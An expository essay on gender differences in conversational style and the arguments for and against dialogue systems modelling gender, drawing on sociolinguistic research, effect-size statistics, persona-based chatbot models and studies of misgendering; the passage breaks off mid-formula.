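# Gender Differences in Conversational Style and Whether Dialogue Systems Should Model Them

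## What conversational style is, and where gender enters a dialogue system

Conversational style is how a person talks, as opposed to what they talk about. It includes how much someone says, how direct and warm they are, and how many hedges or exclamation marks they use. Linguists and psychologists have compared the styles of women and men since the 1970s. Some builders of dialogue systems (software that converses in natural language, more often called chatbots) have used these comparisons to try to make a chatbot sound like a woman or a man, and others to try to fit its replies to the user's gender.

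Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have a job interview tomorrow and asks how to spend the evening. The chatbot could reply, "Aww, the night before is the worst part! Maybe pick three examples from your last job that you're really proud of, and then try to get an early night? You've got this!" or "Pick three examples from your last job. Then go to bed early." Both replies give the same advice, but many readers would call the first feminine and the second masculine. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults chat with language models instructed to be anywhere from "very masculine" to "very feminine". In the transcripts they describe, models with feminine settings wrote longer messages with "aww", "oooh" and occasionally "sweetie", which participants variously found warm, flowery or annoying. Models with masculine settings wrote shorter, more direct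 messages, which some participants found logical and others found rude.

Readers recognise the two styles, but that doesn't mean women and men talk that way. *Do women and men talk differently?* (Stokoe, 2018) compares two recorded phone calls. One caller asks a double-glazing firm, with some hesitation and a "please", whether it would be possible for somebody to come and give a quote. The other tells a vet's receptionist "I need" an appointment for the cat's vaccinations. The hesitant caller is a man and the direct one is a woman, the reverse of the stereotype. Stokoe attributes the difference to the situation. People say "I need" when the matter is fairly pressing, or when they know what the service offers and that they are entitled to it, and "would it be possible" when they are less sure. Two calls are not enough to establish how women and men talk on average, but they do show that a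 speaker's style can be explained without reference to gender.

### Three families of style

The sociolinguist Deborah Tannen uses "conversational style" for the many aspects of how speakers say what they mean. *Don't Just Sit There—Interrupt!* lists some of them, including pacing and pausing, indirectness, tone of voice, sentence patterns, and the choice between telling a story, making a joke and asking a question. A text-only chatbot has no tone of voice, so its style consists of wording, sentence form, punctuation, length and that last choice. Readers do not always separate style from topic. One participant in the experiment by Fadaei and colleagues rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts, which made it sound "like my husband or brother".

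Psychologists measure style by recording conversations and counting particular kinds of utterance. Leaper and Ayres (2007), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Variations in Adults' Language Use*, pooled several decades of such counts and sorted them into categories. Affiliative speech affirms the speaker's connection to the listener, as in "That sounds exhausting, and you handled it well." It includes praise, agreement, small acknowledgments such as "mm", and questions that show the listener has understood. Assertive speech seeks to influence the other person, as in "Send the invoice today." It includes orders, suggestions, giving information, criticism and disagreement.

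Leaper and Ayres treat affiliation and assertion as separate dimensions, not as two ends of one scale. Praise is high on both, because it affirms the listener and also tries to affect how the listener feels. Plain agreement is affiliative but hardly assertive. Criticism is assertive and tends to push the listener away, while a suggestion falls somewhere between. A chatbot's reply can therefore be warmer without being less direct. The two interview replies above are caricatures partly because they differ in both warmth and directness.

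Tentative language softens a statement, as in "I guess the presentation was kind of short." In *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, Leaper and Robnett (2011) count four forms: tag questions (such as the one in their title), hedges ("I guess", "kind of"), expressions of uncertainty ("I'm not sure if this is right, but"), and intensifiers ("that report was *so* hard"). Intensifiers are included, even though "so" seems to strengthen a claim, because the linguist who first proposed the grouping thought that "so" let a speaker avoid a firmer, more absolute word. There is also disagreement about what tentative forms express. A tag question, for example, may show a lack of confidence or simply invite the other person to speak.

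Researchers also count the amount of talk and the number of interruptions, and the number of interruptions depends heavily on how they define one. Stokoe describes a father who breaks into his former partner's sentence about their son's flight. He has just learned that he gave her the wrong departure time, and he wants to correct it before she relies on it. If researchers counted all overlapping speech as interruption, they would record a man interrupting a woman, even though he was helping her.

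### Where the popular picture came from

The grouping of tentative forms goes back to Robin Lakoff, a linguist at Berkeley, who described what she called "women's language" in *Language and Woman's Place* (Lakoff, 1973), an article she expanded into a book two years later. In her account, women name colours more finely than men do ("mauve", "lavender"). They use milder expletives ("oh dear" where a man might say "shit") and admiring adjectives that men avoid, such as "adorable", "charming" and "divine". They add tag questions to their own opinions. A woman asked when dinner will be ready may answer "around six o'clock" with the rising tone of a question, as if seeking permission. Women also add extra politeness to requests, as in "Won't you please close the door?"

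Lakoff gathered these observations mainly by introspection, from her own speech and that of her acquaintances, with some help from television. She acknowledged this and offered the article to prompt further research. She explained the pattern in terms of power. Girls are taught to talk like "little ladies", she argued, and as women they are not taken seriously if they talk that way and are called unfeminine if they don't. She thought the words signal that a speaker stands outside the world of power and money, so they are not inherently feminine, and professors and upper-class British men could use them too. Hall (2004), in *Language and Marginalized Places*, describes how later scholars came to read "women's language" as the speech that a culture associates with women, whoever uses it. On that reading, Lakoff's list may still be a good guide to how people expect women to talk, even where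 women don't talk that way.

Tannen brought the subject to a much larger audience with *You Just Don't Understand* (1990), which Georgetown University's *Deborah Tannen, PhD* page lists as translated into 29 languages. Her best-known contrast is between "rapport talk" and "report talk". Rapport talk maintains a relationship through conversation about people, their lives and their feelings. Report talk passes on information, such as news or facts from a field the speaker knows well. Tannen traces women's preference for rapport talk and indirect requests to habits learned in girlhood, when friends are hard on a girl who seems to put herself above the others. Lakoff's explanation was subordination.

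The popular version is cruder than the original. In an interview headed *Tannen, Deborah*, on the website tompeters.com, Tannen complains that people constantly quote her as saying that all women do one thing and all men another, when she means tendencies. She also gives counterexamples. Women have told her that in business meetings men spend time on irrelevant talk before getting to the information, and men may be more indirect than women about admitting a fault. She calls her examples illustrations, not proof. Neither she nor Lakoff set out to estimate the size of the average difference.

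### How to read an effect size

Researchers measure the difference between two groups with the effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary within the groups. In a hypothetical study that counts tentative expressions in an hour of talk, men average 20.0 and women 22.3, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. Then *d* = (22.3 − 20.0) / 10 = 0.23, which matches the average that Leaper and Robnett found for tentative language across 29 studies. The sign of *d* shows only which group scored higher, and researchers differ on which group they make positive.

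Two other figures make *d* easier to picture. *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities* (Del Giudice, 2022) gives formulas for both, which assume that each group's scores form a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

- **Overlap** is 2Φ(−*d*/2). In the example the curves cross halfway between the averages, at 21.15, which is 0.115 standard deviations from each. About 45.4% of women fall below that point and about 45.4% of men above it. Together these make the shared area, about 91% of either curve.
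- **The chance that a randomly chosen woman scores above a randomly chosen man** is Φ(*d*/√2). The gap between two such people averages 2.3, but it varies with a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1, because both people vary. The gap therefore favours the woman about 56% of the time.

A coin toss would give 50%. For comparison, Del Giudice puts the sex difference in adult height at *d* = 1.63. By the same formulas, the height curves overlap by about 42%, and a random man is taller than a random woman about 88% of the time. Counts of rare features such as tag questions seldom follow a normal distribution, so the percentages for speech are approximations.

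Overlap figures in this literature can differ because overlap can be correctly calculated in more than one way. For *d* = 0.2, Leaper and Robnett give 85%, while the formula above gives 92%. They divide the area the two curves share by the total area the curves cover together, while the formula above divides it by the area under one curve.

The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed the common convention of calling a difference of 0.2 "small", 0.5 "medium" and 0.8 "large". He meant these labels as rough guesses for planning studies, and Del Giudice objects to using them to judge whether a difference matters, since that depends on the purpose. The purpose here is often to choose a style for one person, and an average difference of 0.23 is very little help in making that choice.

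### Where gender enters the system

Gender can enter a present-day chatbot at three places. One is the persona, a description of the character the system speaks as. It usually sits in the system prompt, the instructions a company or developer gives the model before the user types anything. A companion app might use "You are Emma, a cheerful 28-year-old woman. Chat informally." Fadaei and colleagues used a simpler version with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5. Their prompt gave a level on a seven-point scale from "very masculine" to "very feminine", a topic and a request to chat informally. It did not define feminine talk, leaving that to each model.

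Gender can also enter as a fact about the user. The system prompt may include a line from an account profile, such as "User: Daniel, male, 41", or a note that a memory feature saved from an earlier chat. This label is a gender attribute, and making the model's output depend on it is called conditioning. The user may have entered it on a form, or software may have guessed it from a name. The model could then give Daniel the clipped reply to his question about his interview, but give Emma the one that begins with "aww" if she asked the same question.

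The remaining route is the user's own wording, which may carry gender cues without any label. For example, "Write an email to my manager. I need two more weeks" and "Could you help us word an email to our manager? We were hoping for two more weeks" ask for much the same email. *It's How You Ask* (2026) treats directness without collective pronouns as a feature that earlier research documents more often in men, and "we" and "our" as features it documents more often in women. The study took real workplace requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and rewrote them to include features associated with women. These cues changed the models' replies more than explicit markers such as names did. Deleting the gender field from every profile therefore does not remove gender from the system.

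Nearly all the evidence on these routes compares only women with men. *A Cracked Mirror* included 15 non-binary participants, three genderfluid and one agender, too few to plot their ratings beside the others'. The experiment also didn't produce a neutral setting that could serve as a default. When the prompt asked for "neither masculine nor feminine", people rated the result slightly masculine on average. Del Giudice defends the two-way comparison by arguing that sex is biologically binary and that a small number of exceptions does not invalidate the statistics. That may justify the averages, but it doesn't help a designer work out how a non-binary user talks or wants a chatbot to talk.

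The two groups are also less uniform than the labels suggest. Macmillan's *Gender and Language*, a textbook chapter, cites the psychologist Mary Crawford's objection that comparing the sexes treats women as one "global category" and pays little attention to ethnicity, religion, sexuality and economic status. Her objection applies to the data Leaper and Ayres had. They wanted to test whether class and culture changed the differences but could not, because the available samples were mostly middle-class European Americans. Leaper and Robnett included only face-to-face talk, so their figures don't cover people typing to a machine.

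There are three main positions on what designers should do with this evidence. The first is that a dialogue system should model gender, because speakers differ by gender and a chatbot that reflects this will sound more natural and suit its users better. The second is that it should not, because the differences are too small and too dependent on the situation to determine anyone's style, and a system built on them will turn an average into a stereotype. The third is that designers should leave gender out and adapt the system to the individual user, and *Mind the Style* (2026), a study of friendly and direct chatbots, argues for style options that users can see and control.

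## The case for modelling gender in dialogue

The case for modelling gender starts from a broader complaint that language software processes what people say without accounting for who is saying it to whom. In *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, Hovy and Yang (2021) compare their field to economics before the 1970s, when economists assumed that people always act rationally. That assumption made behaviour easy to model but left out much of how people make decisions. They argue that treating language as pure information has similar limits, because it works for tasks such as search but works poorly for sarcasm, politeness and conversation. They list seven social factors that software should take into account, starting with the speaker and the receiver. In *Socially Aware Language Technologies*, Yang, Hovy and colleagues make the same complaint about large language models,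 which they think have improved far more on linguistic problems than on social ones.

This complaint is not specific to gender, which Hovy and Yang mention alongside age, ethnicity, class and dialect. In *Listener's Social Identity Matters in Personalised Response Generation*, Chen, Zheng and Du (2020) had data on the gender, age, location and interests of millions of speakers, and chose gender as a typical example that would keep their experiments simple. But the arguments for modelling gender are more specific than "social factors matter", and they differ considerably in strength.

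### A character should sound like one person

In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) trained a chatbot on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation and then asked it the same questions in different words. Its answers were inconsistent, giving its home as Los Angeles, Madrid and England, its age as 16 and 18, and its subject of study as psychology and English literature. Such a model picks the most likely reply to each message, and the most likely replies to two versions of a question may come from different people. Hovy and Yang describe this as averaging over speakers, which virtually ignores their individual personalities.

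Gender causes the same problem. Li and colleagues note that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?", whereas "I'm pregnant" is consistent only if the character also says she is a girl when asked. A chatbot with no settled gender could say it is pregnant and then say it is a guy two messages later.

People seldom state their gender outright, so the case for modelling it covers wording as well as stated facts. *Personalized Dialogue Generation with Diversified Traits* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Weibo, a large Chinese social network. A man teases a woman for choosing fashion over comfort in cold weather, and she replies that she is a tomboy who prefers comfort. The word "tomboy" implies her gender without stating it. To play a woman convincingly, a chatbot would have to include such hints where they fit and leave them out elsewhere.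 Zheng and colleagues think this is worth the effort because a consistent personality helps a system gain the user's confidence and trust.

However, a female character can be consistent without resembling the average woman, because consistency only requires her to stay the same. Emma, the cheerful 28-year-old in a companion app, would be consistent if she wrote short, blunt messages every day.

### Speakers adjust to their listeners

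People tend to adapt their language to the other person's during a conversation, mostly without noticing, which linguists call accommodation. Speakers also adjust to what they already know about a listener. Hovy and Yang imagine a child who asks where the sun goes at night and gets an answer based on Newton's celestial mechanics. The answer may be correct, but the speaker has misjudged the listener. Chen and colleagues apply this to gender. Most personalised chatbots of their time had a description of the speaker but none of the listener, so, unlike people, they talked to everyone in the same way.

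Li and colleagues take a good example of adjusting to a listener from the television series *Friends*, in which Ross often talks differently to his sister Monica than to Rachel, his on-again, off-again girlfriend. Monica and Rachel are both women, so a gender label for the listener would miss this difference, which comes from the relationship.

Present-day chatbots also adjust to their users without any label. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured this in WildChat, using conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. For a given feature, such as negation, her score is

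P(reply has the feature | message has it) − P(reply has the feature).

Suppose half of all ChatGPT's replies contain a negation, and 71% of its replies to messages containing a negation do. The score is then 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21, which is about what Blevins found for negation in English. Averaged over common function words such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, ChatGPT scored 0.068 in English and its users scored 0.035. People talking to other people scored between 0.020 and 0.036. The gap was wider for nouns, where ChatGPT scored 0.442 and its users 0.141, though some of that is expected because an answer has to mention the subject of the question. ChatGPT adjusted more than its users did in all eight languages.

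The conversations come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models, but open-source models show a similar tendency. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, found that these models often matched the style of a conversation more closely than people did. They also matched different kinds of words, which suggests a different mechanism. Matching too closely makes these models unlike people, just as ignoring the listener would. A gender label could add most at the start of a conversation, before the user has written enough for the model to match.

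### Some languages force a choice

An English-speaking chatbot can write "I made a list" without revealing a gender. In Polish, the past tense has a masculine and a feminine ending even in the first person, so the chatbot must write either "Zrobiłem listę", as a man would, or "Zrobiłam listę", as a woman would. "I'm ready" is similarly "gotowy" or "gotowa". The chatbot must also choose a gender for the user, because "Did you make a list?" is "Zrobiłeś listę?" to a man and "Zrobiłaś listę?" to a woman.

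Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that language models have no stable grammatical "I" in such sentences, and that they often copy the gendered form the user has just used or switch gender partway through. She offers this as an interpretation; her measurements cover only how models split Polish words into pieces. But Polish grammar itself makes a chatbot present itself as male or female whenever it reports what it has done, even if its designers never thought about gender.

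Urdu has the same feature in the future tense, where "I will do" is "karunga" from a man and "karungi" from a woman. For *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) built a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health for college women in Lahore, and 13 women used it for two weeks. The designers had not set a gender, but the chatbot used "karungi" for itself, and one participant said this made her more comfortable. Participants' sense of the chatbot's gender interacted with their beliefs about purdah, the practice of concealment, and affected how freely they asked intimate questions. The study is too small to estimate how common such reactions are, but it shows that a verb ending can matter to a user.

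Translators have dealt with this problem for longer than chatbot designers have. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (Vanmassenhove, 2020) describes how Google's system translated "I am beautiful" and "I am a surgeon" into Spanish with masculine forms, but used feminine forms when the speaker was described as a beautiful surgeon. A human translator with no further context would have to offer both versions or justify a default. An earlier paper, *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), treats correct gender agreement as a matter of "basic politeness".

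This is the hardest of the arguments to answer, because a designer cannot simply leave gender out. Rewording helps only sometimes. A Polish chatbot can write "Lista jest gotowa" ("The list is ready"), in which the adjective agrees with the list and not with the speaker, but it would sound odd if it never said what it had done. However, the argument supports only a setting for grammatical forms, which a user could choose directly. It gives no reason to make a chatbot warmer or more hesitant, since the feminine "Zrobiłam listę" ("I made the list") is as blunt as the masculine "Zrobiłem listę".

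### A neutral style may be a masculine one

Proponents of modelling gender argue that an English chatbot may be gendered even if its designer leaves gender out of every prompt and profile, because a model trained on a lot of men's writing will default to a masculine style.

Translation offers a way to test this, because the original text provides a comparison. In *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020) took about 400 online reviews in each of five languages, written by women and men in roughly equal numbers. They translated the reviews with Google Translate, Bing and DeepL, and used software to guess each reviewer's gender before and after translation. The software attributed 48% of the German originals to women, but only 35% to 37% of their English translations, depending on the translation system, although nobody had asked for a masculine style. The software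 was right only about two times in three, so the exact percentages mean little. But it split reviews originally written in English almost evenly, 49 to 51, which suggests that the shift came from the translation.

The shift did not occur in every language pair. French reviews were nearly as balanced after translation as before, and English reviews translated into German sounded more female than the originals, with 58% or 59% attributed to women.

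Masculine defaults are easier to spot in grammar. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) counts the masculine nouns that language models use in French for people in general. "Utilisateur", the masculine word for "user", appears 1,057 times in the replies from one experiment. In speech translation, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that systems relied more on cues to the speaker's gender when producing feminine forms, while masculine forms owed more to the systems' built-in bias. Japanese provides a counterexample. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), which tested how people perceive ChatGPT when it uses different words for "I", participants read the supposedly neutral "watashi", written in kanji, as somewhat feminine.

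Leaving gender out therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral style, and in English the default may well lean masculine, as it did when Fadaei and colleagues asked for "neither masculine nor feminine". It is less clear what designers should do about that. In translation, the remedy is to keep any signal of the author's gender in the original. *Personalized Machine Translation* (2016) describes systems that accounted for the author's gender and preserved more of that signal without losing overall quality. But a chatbot has no original to be faithful to, so a designer who finds that its default sounds masculine could just as well change the default for everyone.

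### Speaker embeddings and PersonalDialog

To give a chatbot a consistent character, Li and colleagues represented each speaker with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. They collected about 25 million three-turn exchanges involving 74,003 Twitter users and gave each user an embedding. The model predicted each word of a reply from the previous word, its internal state and the replying user's embedding. When a prediction was wrong, training adjusted that embedding along with the rest of the model.

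The model had no labels for users' gender, age or country. It learned similar embeddings for users who wrote similar replies, so it could use what one user had said to answer for another. For example, if two users both sound British and only one has said that he lives in the UK, the model becomes more likely to answer "in the UK" for the other too.

Li and colleagues then added the listener. If *v*ᵢ is the speaker's embedding and *v*ⱼ is the listener's, their model computes

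*V*ᵢⱼ = tanh(*W*₁*v*ᵢ + *W*₂*v*ⱼ),

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of learned weights and tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. The two tables differ, so Ross talking to Rachel gets a different combination from Rachel talking to Ross. They trained this version on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*. When Ross asked Rachel "Do you love me?", the model had her answer, "Of course I love you. (kisses him)", with the right pronoun for Ross.

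The measured gains were modest. On Twitter, speaker embeddings lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 47.2 to 42.2. Human judges comparing answers from both systems found the one with speaker embeddings more consistent in 56.7% of cases, excluding ties. Modelling the listener as well made no significant difference, which Li and colleagues attributed to the small number of scripts.

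To learn individual embeddings, a model needs many messages from each person. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using one gender embedding for all the women in their data and another for all the men, so the model could learn each embedding from many people's messages. For this they built PersonalDialog, a collection of 20.83 million conversations among 8.47 million Weibo users, labelled with the gender (male or female), age and location on users' public profiles. The average age was 25, and the average conversation had fewer than three messages.

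Their best generator combined gender, age and location, and reweighted them at every word. Another weight, between 0 and 1, set how much these traits affected the choice of the next word relative to the conversation so far. To test the generator, they produced replies to the same posts once as a woman and once as a man, then used a classifier to predict the gender used for each reply. The classifier was right 77.1% of the time for the full generator, compared with 50.2%, about chance, for a model without traits.

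Zheng and colleagues also tested a version given only the speaker's gender, and the classifier identified that gender correctly from 73.5% of its replies. Human raters, however, scored its appropriate use of traits at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.89 for the plain model and 3.97 for the full generator. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a model given a single trait tends to express it in every reply, even though many replies don't need to express any. In response to a post about an "ideal boyfriend", the gender-only version answered "You are my little lover!" as a man and "He is mine" as a woman.

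### Adding the listener's gender

Zheng and colleagues had recorded the gender of the person being answered but left it out of their model. Chen and colleagues, two of whom had worked on PersonalDialog, included it in theirs. In earlier work, giving a chatbot a description of its listener had made one system worse and another better.

1. Each training example consists of a post, a reply and one of four labels: ff, mf, fm or mm. The listener's letter comes first, so mf is a woman replying to a man and fm is a man replying to a woman.
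2. The model converts the post into vectors (lists of numbers). It starts from a Chinese language model that already produces fluent text, so it doesn't have to learn Chinese from the replies.
3. The model writes the reply one word at a time. In each block of the decoder, the part that produces the reply, it computes

 *R* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2 + *Y* + *S*.

*P* is the information the model takes from the reply so far, and *Q* is the information it takes from the post. *Y* represents the words already written, and *S* is the style embedding, a vector the model has learned for the label. Later steps turn *R* into a probability for every possible next word. The model then adds a word to the reply and repeats the process.

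If each vector were a single number, with *P* = 0.4, *Q* = 0.8 and *Y* = 0.1, *R* would be 0.7 without the style embedding *S*. An *S* of 0.3 for a woman replying to a woman would raise *R* to 1.0, and an *S* of −0.2 for a man replying to a man would lower it to 0.5, so the model would favour different words in reply to the same post. The real vectors contain many numbers, which training sets so that the replies resemble those that Weibo users with the same label wrote.

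Chen and colleagues trained three versions. One used only the speaker's gender, as in earlier work, and another used all four labels. The third kept ff and mm but merged mf and fm into a single mixed-gender label, on the theory that women and men imitate each other when they talk and so become hard to tell apart. The researchers then ran the replies through classifiers that predict gender from wording.

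| Labels | Classifier recovers the label | Classifier recovers the speaker's gender | Words typical of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, male | 76.5% (chance: 50%) | 76.5% | 41.4% |
| ff, mixed, mm | 48.0% (chance: 33%) | not tested | 46.9% |
| ff, mf, fm, mm | 63.0% (chance: 25%) | 84.0% | 55.4% |

Adding the listener's gender raised recognition of the speaker's gender from 76.5% to 84.0%. The same two-way classifier produced both numbers, so this is the fairest comparison in the table. Chen and colleagues explain that the model accounts for how a speaker's style changes with the listener, and so uses more words that reflect the speaker's identity. A single "female" label combines replies to women with replies to men, which obscures the differences in style between them.

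Only 25.8% of the words that the model produced for the merged label were typical of mixed-gender conversation, compared with 69.0% for women talking to women and 46.0% for men talking to men. Women and men on Weibo became more alike when they talked to each other, but each group kept some of its own habits, so a model trained with one label for both probably learns a blend that neither uses.

The 84% is easy to overinterpret because the classifier reads 20 replies joined together, not a single message. Any word typical of a gender on Weibo, such as a phone brand for men or a pop star's name for women, can also raise the score, whether or not it helps the reply. On BLEU, which measures how closely generated replies match real ones, the four-label version scored 3.60 and the two-label version 3.94, a difference that Chen and colleagues do not regard as significant. Nobody asked users whether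 they preferred the replies or whether the replies made sense. The experiment also used only the first exchange of each conversation, so the speakers had no time to adapt to each other.

The experiment shows that the label controls the output and that the listener's gender carries information a model can use. But Chen and colleagues write in their ethical statement that gender is notoriously difficult to detect, that misgendering people harms them, and that they are not using the system in real applications and will not do so. They hoped their findings would help others reduce gender bias in chatbots.

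### From a trained label to a line of text

A designer who wants a female character no longer needs a style embedding or millions of labelled replies, because a one-line persona like Emma's in the system prompt is enough. The model processes that line as part of the text it is continuing, so the line can influence every word, much as the decoder of Chen and colleagues added *S* in every block. Unlike that decoder, a large language model needs no separately trained vector, because it has already learned what to associate with "woman" from its general training.

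*Speaker Information Can Guide Models to Better Inductive Biases* (2022) describes speakers to a model in ordinary phrases to predict when bilingual people will switch between English and Spanish. Phrases about a speaker's language preferences influenced the predictions most, while gender was "almost never influential". It is easy to add more plain-word descriptions, so a model can also be given facts that may be more useful than gender.

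Developers can also prompt a model not to assume a gender. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) uses one model to write a dialogue and a verifier to check it for gender mistakes and assumptions. The first model then rewrites the dialogue using the verifier's feedback.

The change makes gendered characters much easier to build, but it also loosens their connection to real speakers. In PersonalDialog, "female" stood for what millions of Weibo users who identified as women had written, whereas "woman" in a persona prompt stands for whatever a model has learned from text by and about women, including novels, advice columns and jokes about how women talk. The designer has no comparable set of replies to check Emma against, but can specify the wanted style directly in the prompt. "Use feminine verb forms for yourself, keep messages short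 and don't use pet names" gives a Polish chatbot a consistent grammatical gender and lets the designer choose how warm and direct it is.

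## The case against using gender to set style

A designer who can ask a model directly for short messages and no pet names has less need for a gender label, but that doesn't make using one wrong. Critics of gendered style go further and argue that a two-value label misdescribes gender, that guessing a user's gender harms people when the guess is wrong, that a chatbot spreads the stereotypes it has learned, and that it is unfair to treat one person according to a group average, even an accurate one. These arguments are independent of one another and apply to different systems. For example, a chatbot that plays Emma the same way for everyone never has to guess a user's gender.

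### Gender is partly something people do

A model with a gender attribute treats gender as settled before the conversation starts and then uses it to shape the talk. Many theorists think that talk also helps produce gender. In *Gender Trouble* (1990), the philosopher Judith Butler argued that gender is performative, meaning that people produce it by repeating acts their society recognises as masculine or feminine. The repetition makes gender look like the expression of something fixed underneath. Talking is one of those acts. Butler did not mean that people can change their gender at will. Larson (2017) explains in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing* that, in theories of this kind, norms constrain how people perform gender and each performance reinforces the norms.

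In *Think Practically and Look Locally* (1992), the linguists Penelope Eckert and Sally McConnell-Ginet argue that people learn these ways of talking in "communities of practice", groups whose members regularly do things together, such as a family, a team or an office. Eckert had studied a high school in the Detroit suburbs where many students were either "jocks", who built their social lives around school activities, or "burnouts", who built theirs around the neighbourhood and the city. On several vowels, jock girls and burnout girls differed from each other more than jock boys and burnout boys did, so an average for all girls would have described neither group.

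If this is right, the input "female" covers many ways of talking, and one woman may use several of them in a day. A female surgeon may give clipped orders during an operation and say "aww" to a frightened patient an hour later. The input is the same both times, so it can't explain the change.

Someone could accept all this and still defend using the gender label, because a label can help predict style without naming its cause. A postcode can help a shop predict who will buy a lawnmower, even though it doesn't cause the purchase. Chen and colleagues needed only a regularity in how Weibo users with each label wrote, and they found one. Norms that constrain how people talk would likely produce such regularities.

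This is a good reply about prediction, but researchers who start with two labels have trouble discovering that two are not enough. Larson borrows earlier researchers' image of a "house of mirrors", in which a study built on a binary can find evidence only for the binary. One of his examples is a study that tried to predict the gender of 1,000 Twitter users from their tweets. To find users of known gender, the researchers started from sources such as sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for women or men. Software trained on these users may learn how sorority members write, which would be of little use in identifying women who would never join a sorority.

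Larson does not ask people to stop using gender as a variable. He asks researchers and developers who use it to do four things:

1. **Say what they mean by gender.** They might mean the everyday notion that equates it with biological sex, or the performative one. They might also mean a score on a psychological scale that counts self-reliance as masculine and sympathy as feminine.
2. **Leave gender out unless the purpose requires it.**
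3. **Explain who assigned the labels and how.** Larson calls people's own answers the gold standard, though a 76-year-old American and a 20-year-old who has just moved from Turkey to Germany may both answer "female" and mean different things.
4. **Respect the difficulty of answering.** A form with two boxes excludes some people, and a third box marked "other" may insult them.

PersonalDialog meets part of the third requirement because its labels came from users' public profiles. Larson would also want to know which gender options the site offered, how many users gave no answer, and how many posed as someone of another gender.

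For a chatbot's style, the second requirement is the hardest to meet. Larson gives the example of a marketer who wants to reach independent, athletic customers and can look for those traits without regard to gender. Similarly, a designer who wants to give direct replies to people who like directness can look for that preference instead of gender. Polish verb endings do meet the requirement, because the grammar requires a choice. Tests for bias also meet it. When a reviewer worried that the rule would discourage developers from checking whether their systems treat women and men equally, Larson answered that gender is a necessary category for such checks. Under the category argument, designers can therefore use a gender label if they justify it.

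### Guessing wrong

The argument from misgendering is about systems that decide a user's gender without asking. The best-known version concerns software that recognises gender from faces. For *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) read 58 papers on such software and found that about 95% treated gender as binary and 72% treated it as unchangeable. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a picture tagged as female showed "a man in a wig", and did not consider that the person might be trans.

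Misgendering someone means referring to them in terms that don't match their gender. Keyes cites research which found that this affects people's self-esteem and makes them feel more stigmatised. One of the papers proposed a billboard that would show cars to men and dresses to women. Keyes asks readers to imagine a trans man who sees the billboard switch to dresses as he approaches. Even if he likes dresses, he now knows that the billboard classified him as a woman.

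A chatbot's wrong guess is often less visible. English "you" has no gender, so if a chatbot takes the same man for a woman, its replies may become warmer and he may never find out why. In Polish he would see the mistake whenever the chatbot mentioned something he had done. In English the mistake can show when a chatbot writes on someone's behalf. One participant in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, by Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), had an androgynous name, and ChatGPT kept replacing it with women's names.

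Keyes argues that an error rate which falls mainly on one group is discrimination, and that trans and non-binary people already meet the same error in most other places. Keyes is answering the objection that every system makes mistakes and that these people are a small share of users. A made-up example shows why raising accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 980 of them women or men and 20 non-binary, and guesses gender correctly for 90% of the women and men. It mislabels 98 of them and all 20 non-binary users, so its overall accuracy is 88.2%. If the developers raise the 90% to 99%, the errors among women and men fall to about ten, but all 20 non-binary users still get a wrong label because the system has no correct one for them.

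Keyes argues that adding more categories and training on data from more trans people would not solve the problem, because being trans means that a person's own knowledge of their gender takes precedence over what others assign. Keyes therefore calls an inclusive system for assigning gender without consent "a contradiction in terms". This is a strong objection to inferring gender, but it doesn't apply to labels that people give themselves, as when a user sets a chatbot to address her with feminine verb forms.

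A correct label can cause a different problem. Gaba and colleagues interviewed 25 people, nine of them non-binary or transgender, about short stories written by ChatGPT. The prompts asked for a story about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just "a person" doing something ordinary, such as buying a car or applying for jobs. When the prompt named a gender, the model did not have to guess it, but many of the stories about non-binary characters were still about being non-binary. The characters struggled with misgendering and with whether to disclose their identity. In one story, a character liked a car's ability to meet diverse needs because it reflected "their fluid identity". One woman said, "They're just non-binary, not a mythical creature", and several non-binary participants called such stories condescending.

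Leaving out the gender did not please everyone either. When asked for stories about "a person", ChatGPT made the character a woman in 22 of 40 stories and a man in 15, and used no pronoun in the other three. Some non-binary participants liked the more neutral stories, while others thought the stories ignored people like them. Several participants wanted the model to ask clarifying questions. The stories came from ChatGPT 3.5 in February 2024, so they are a poor guide to present-day models. Participants were also judging characters, not replies to themselves. Still, the interviews show that people can object to a stereotype even when the gender label behind it is correct.

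A designer who asks for pronouns also has to check that the model keeps using them. Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, built tests for this and ran them on 22 language models. The tests cover eleven sets of pronouns, including singular "they" and newer forms such as "xe" and "ze". A model continues a text about someone, and its accuracy for each set is the share of pronouns in its output that match the ones in the prompt. The overall score is

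1 / (1 + σ/μ),

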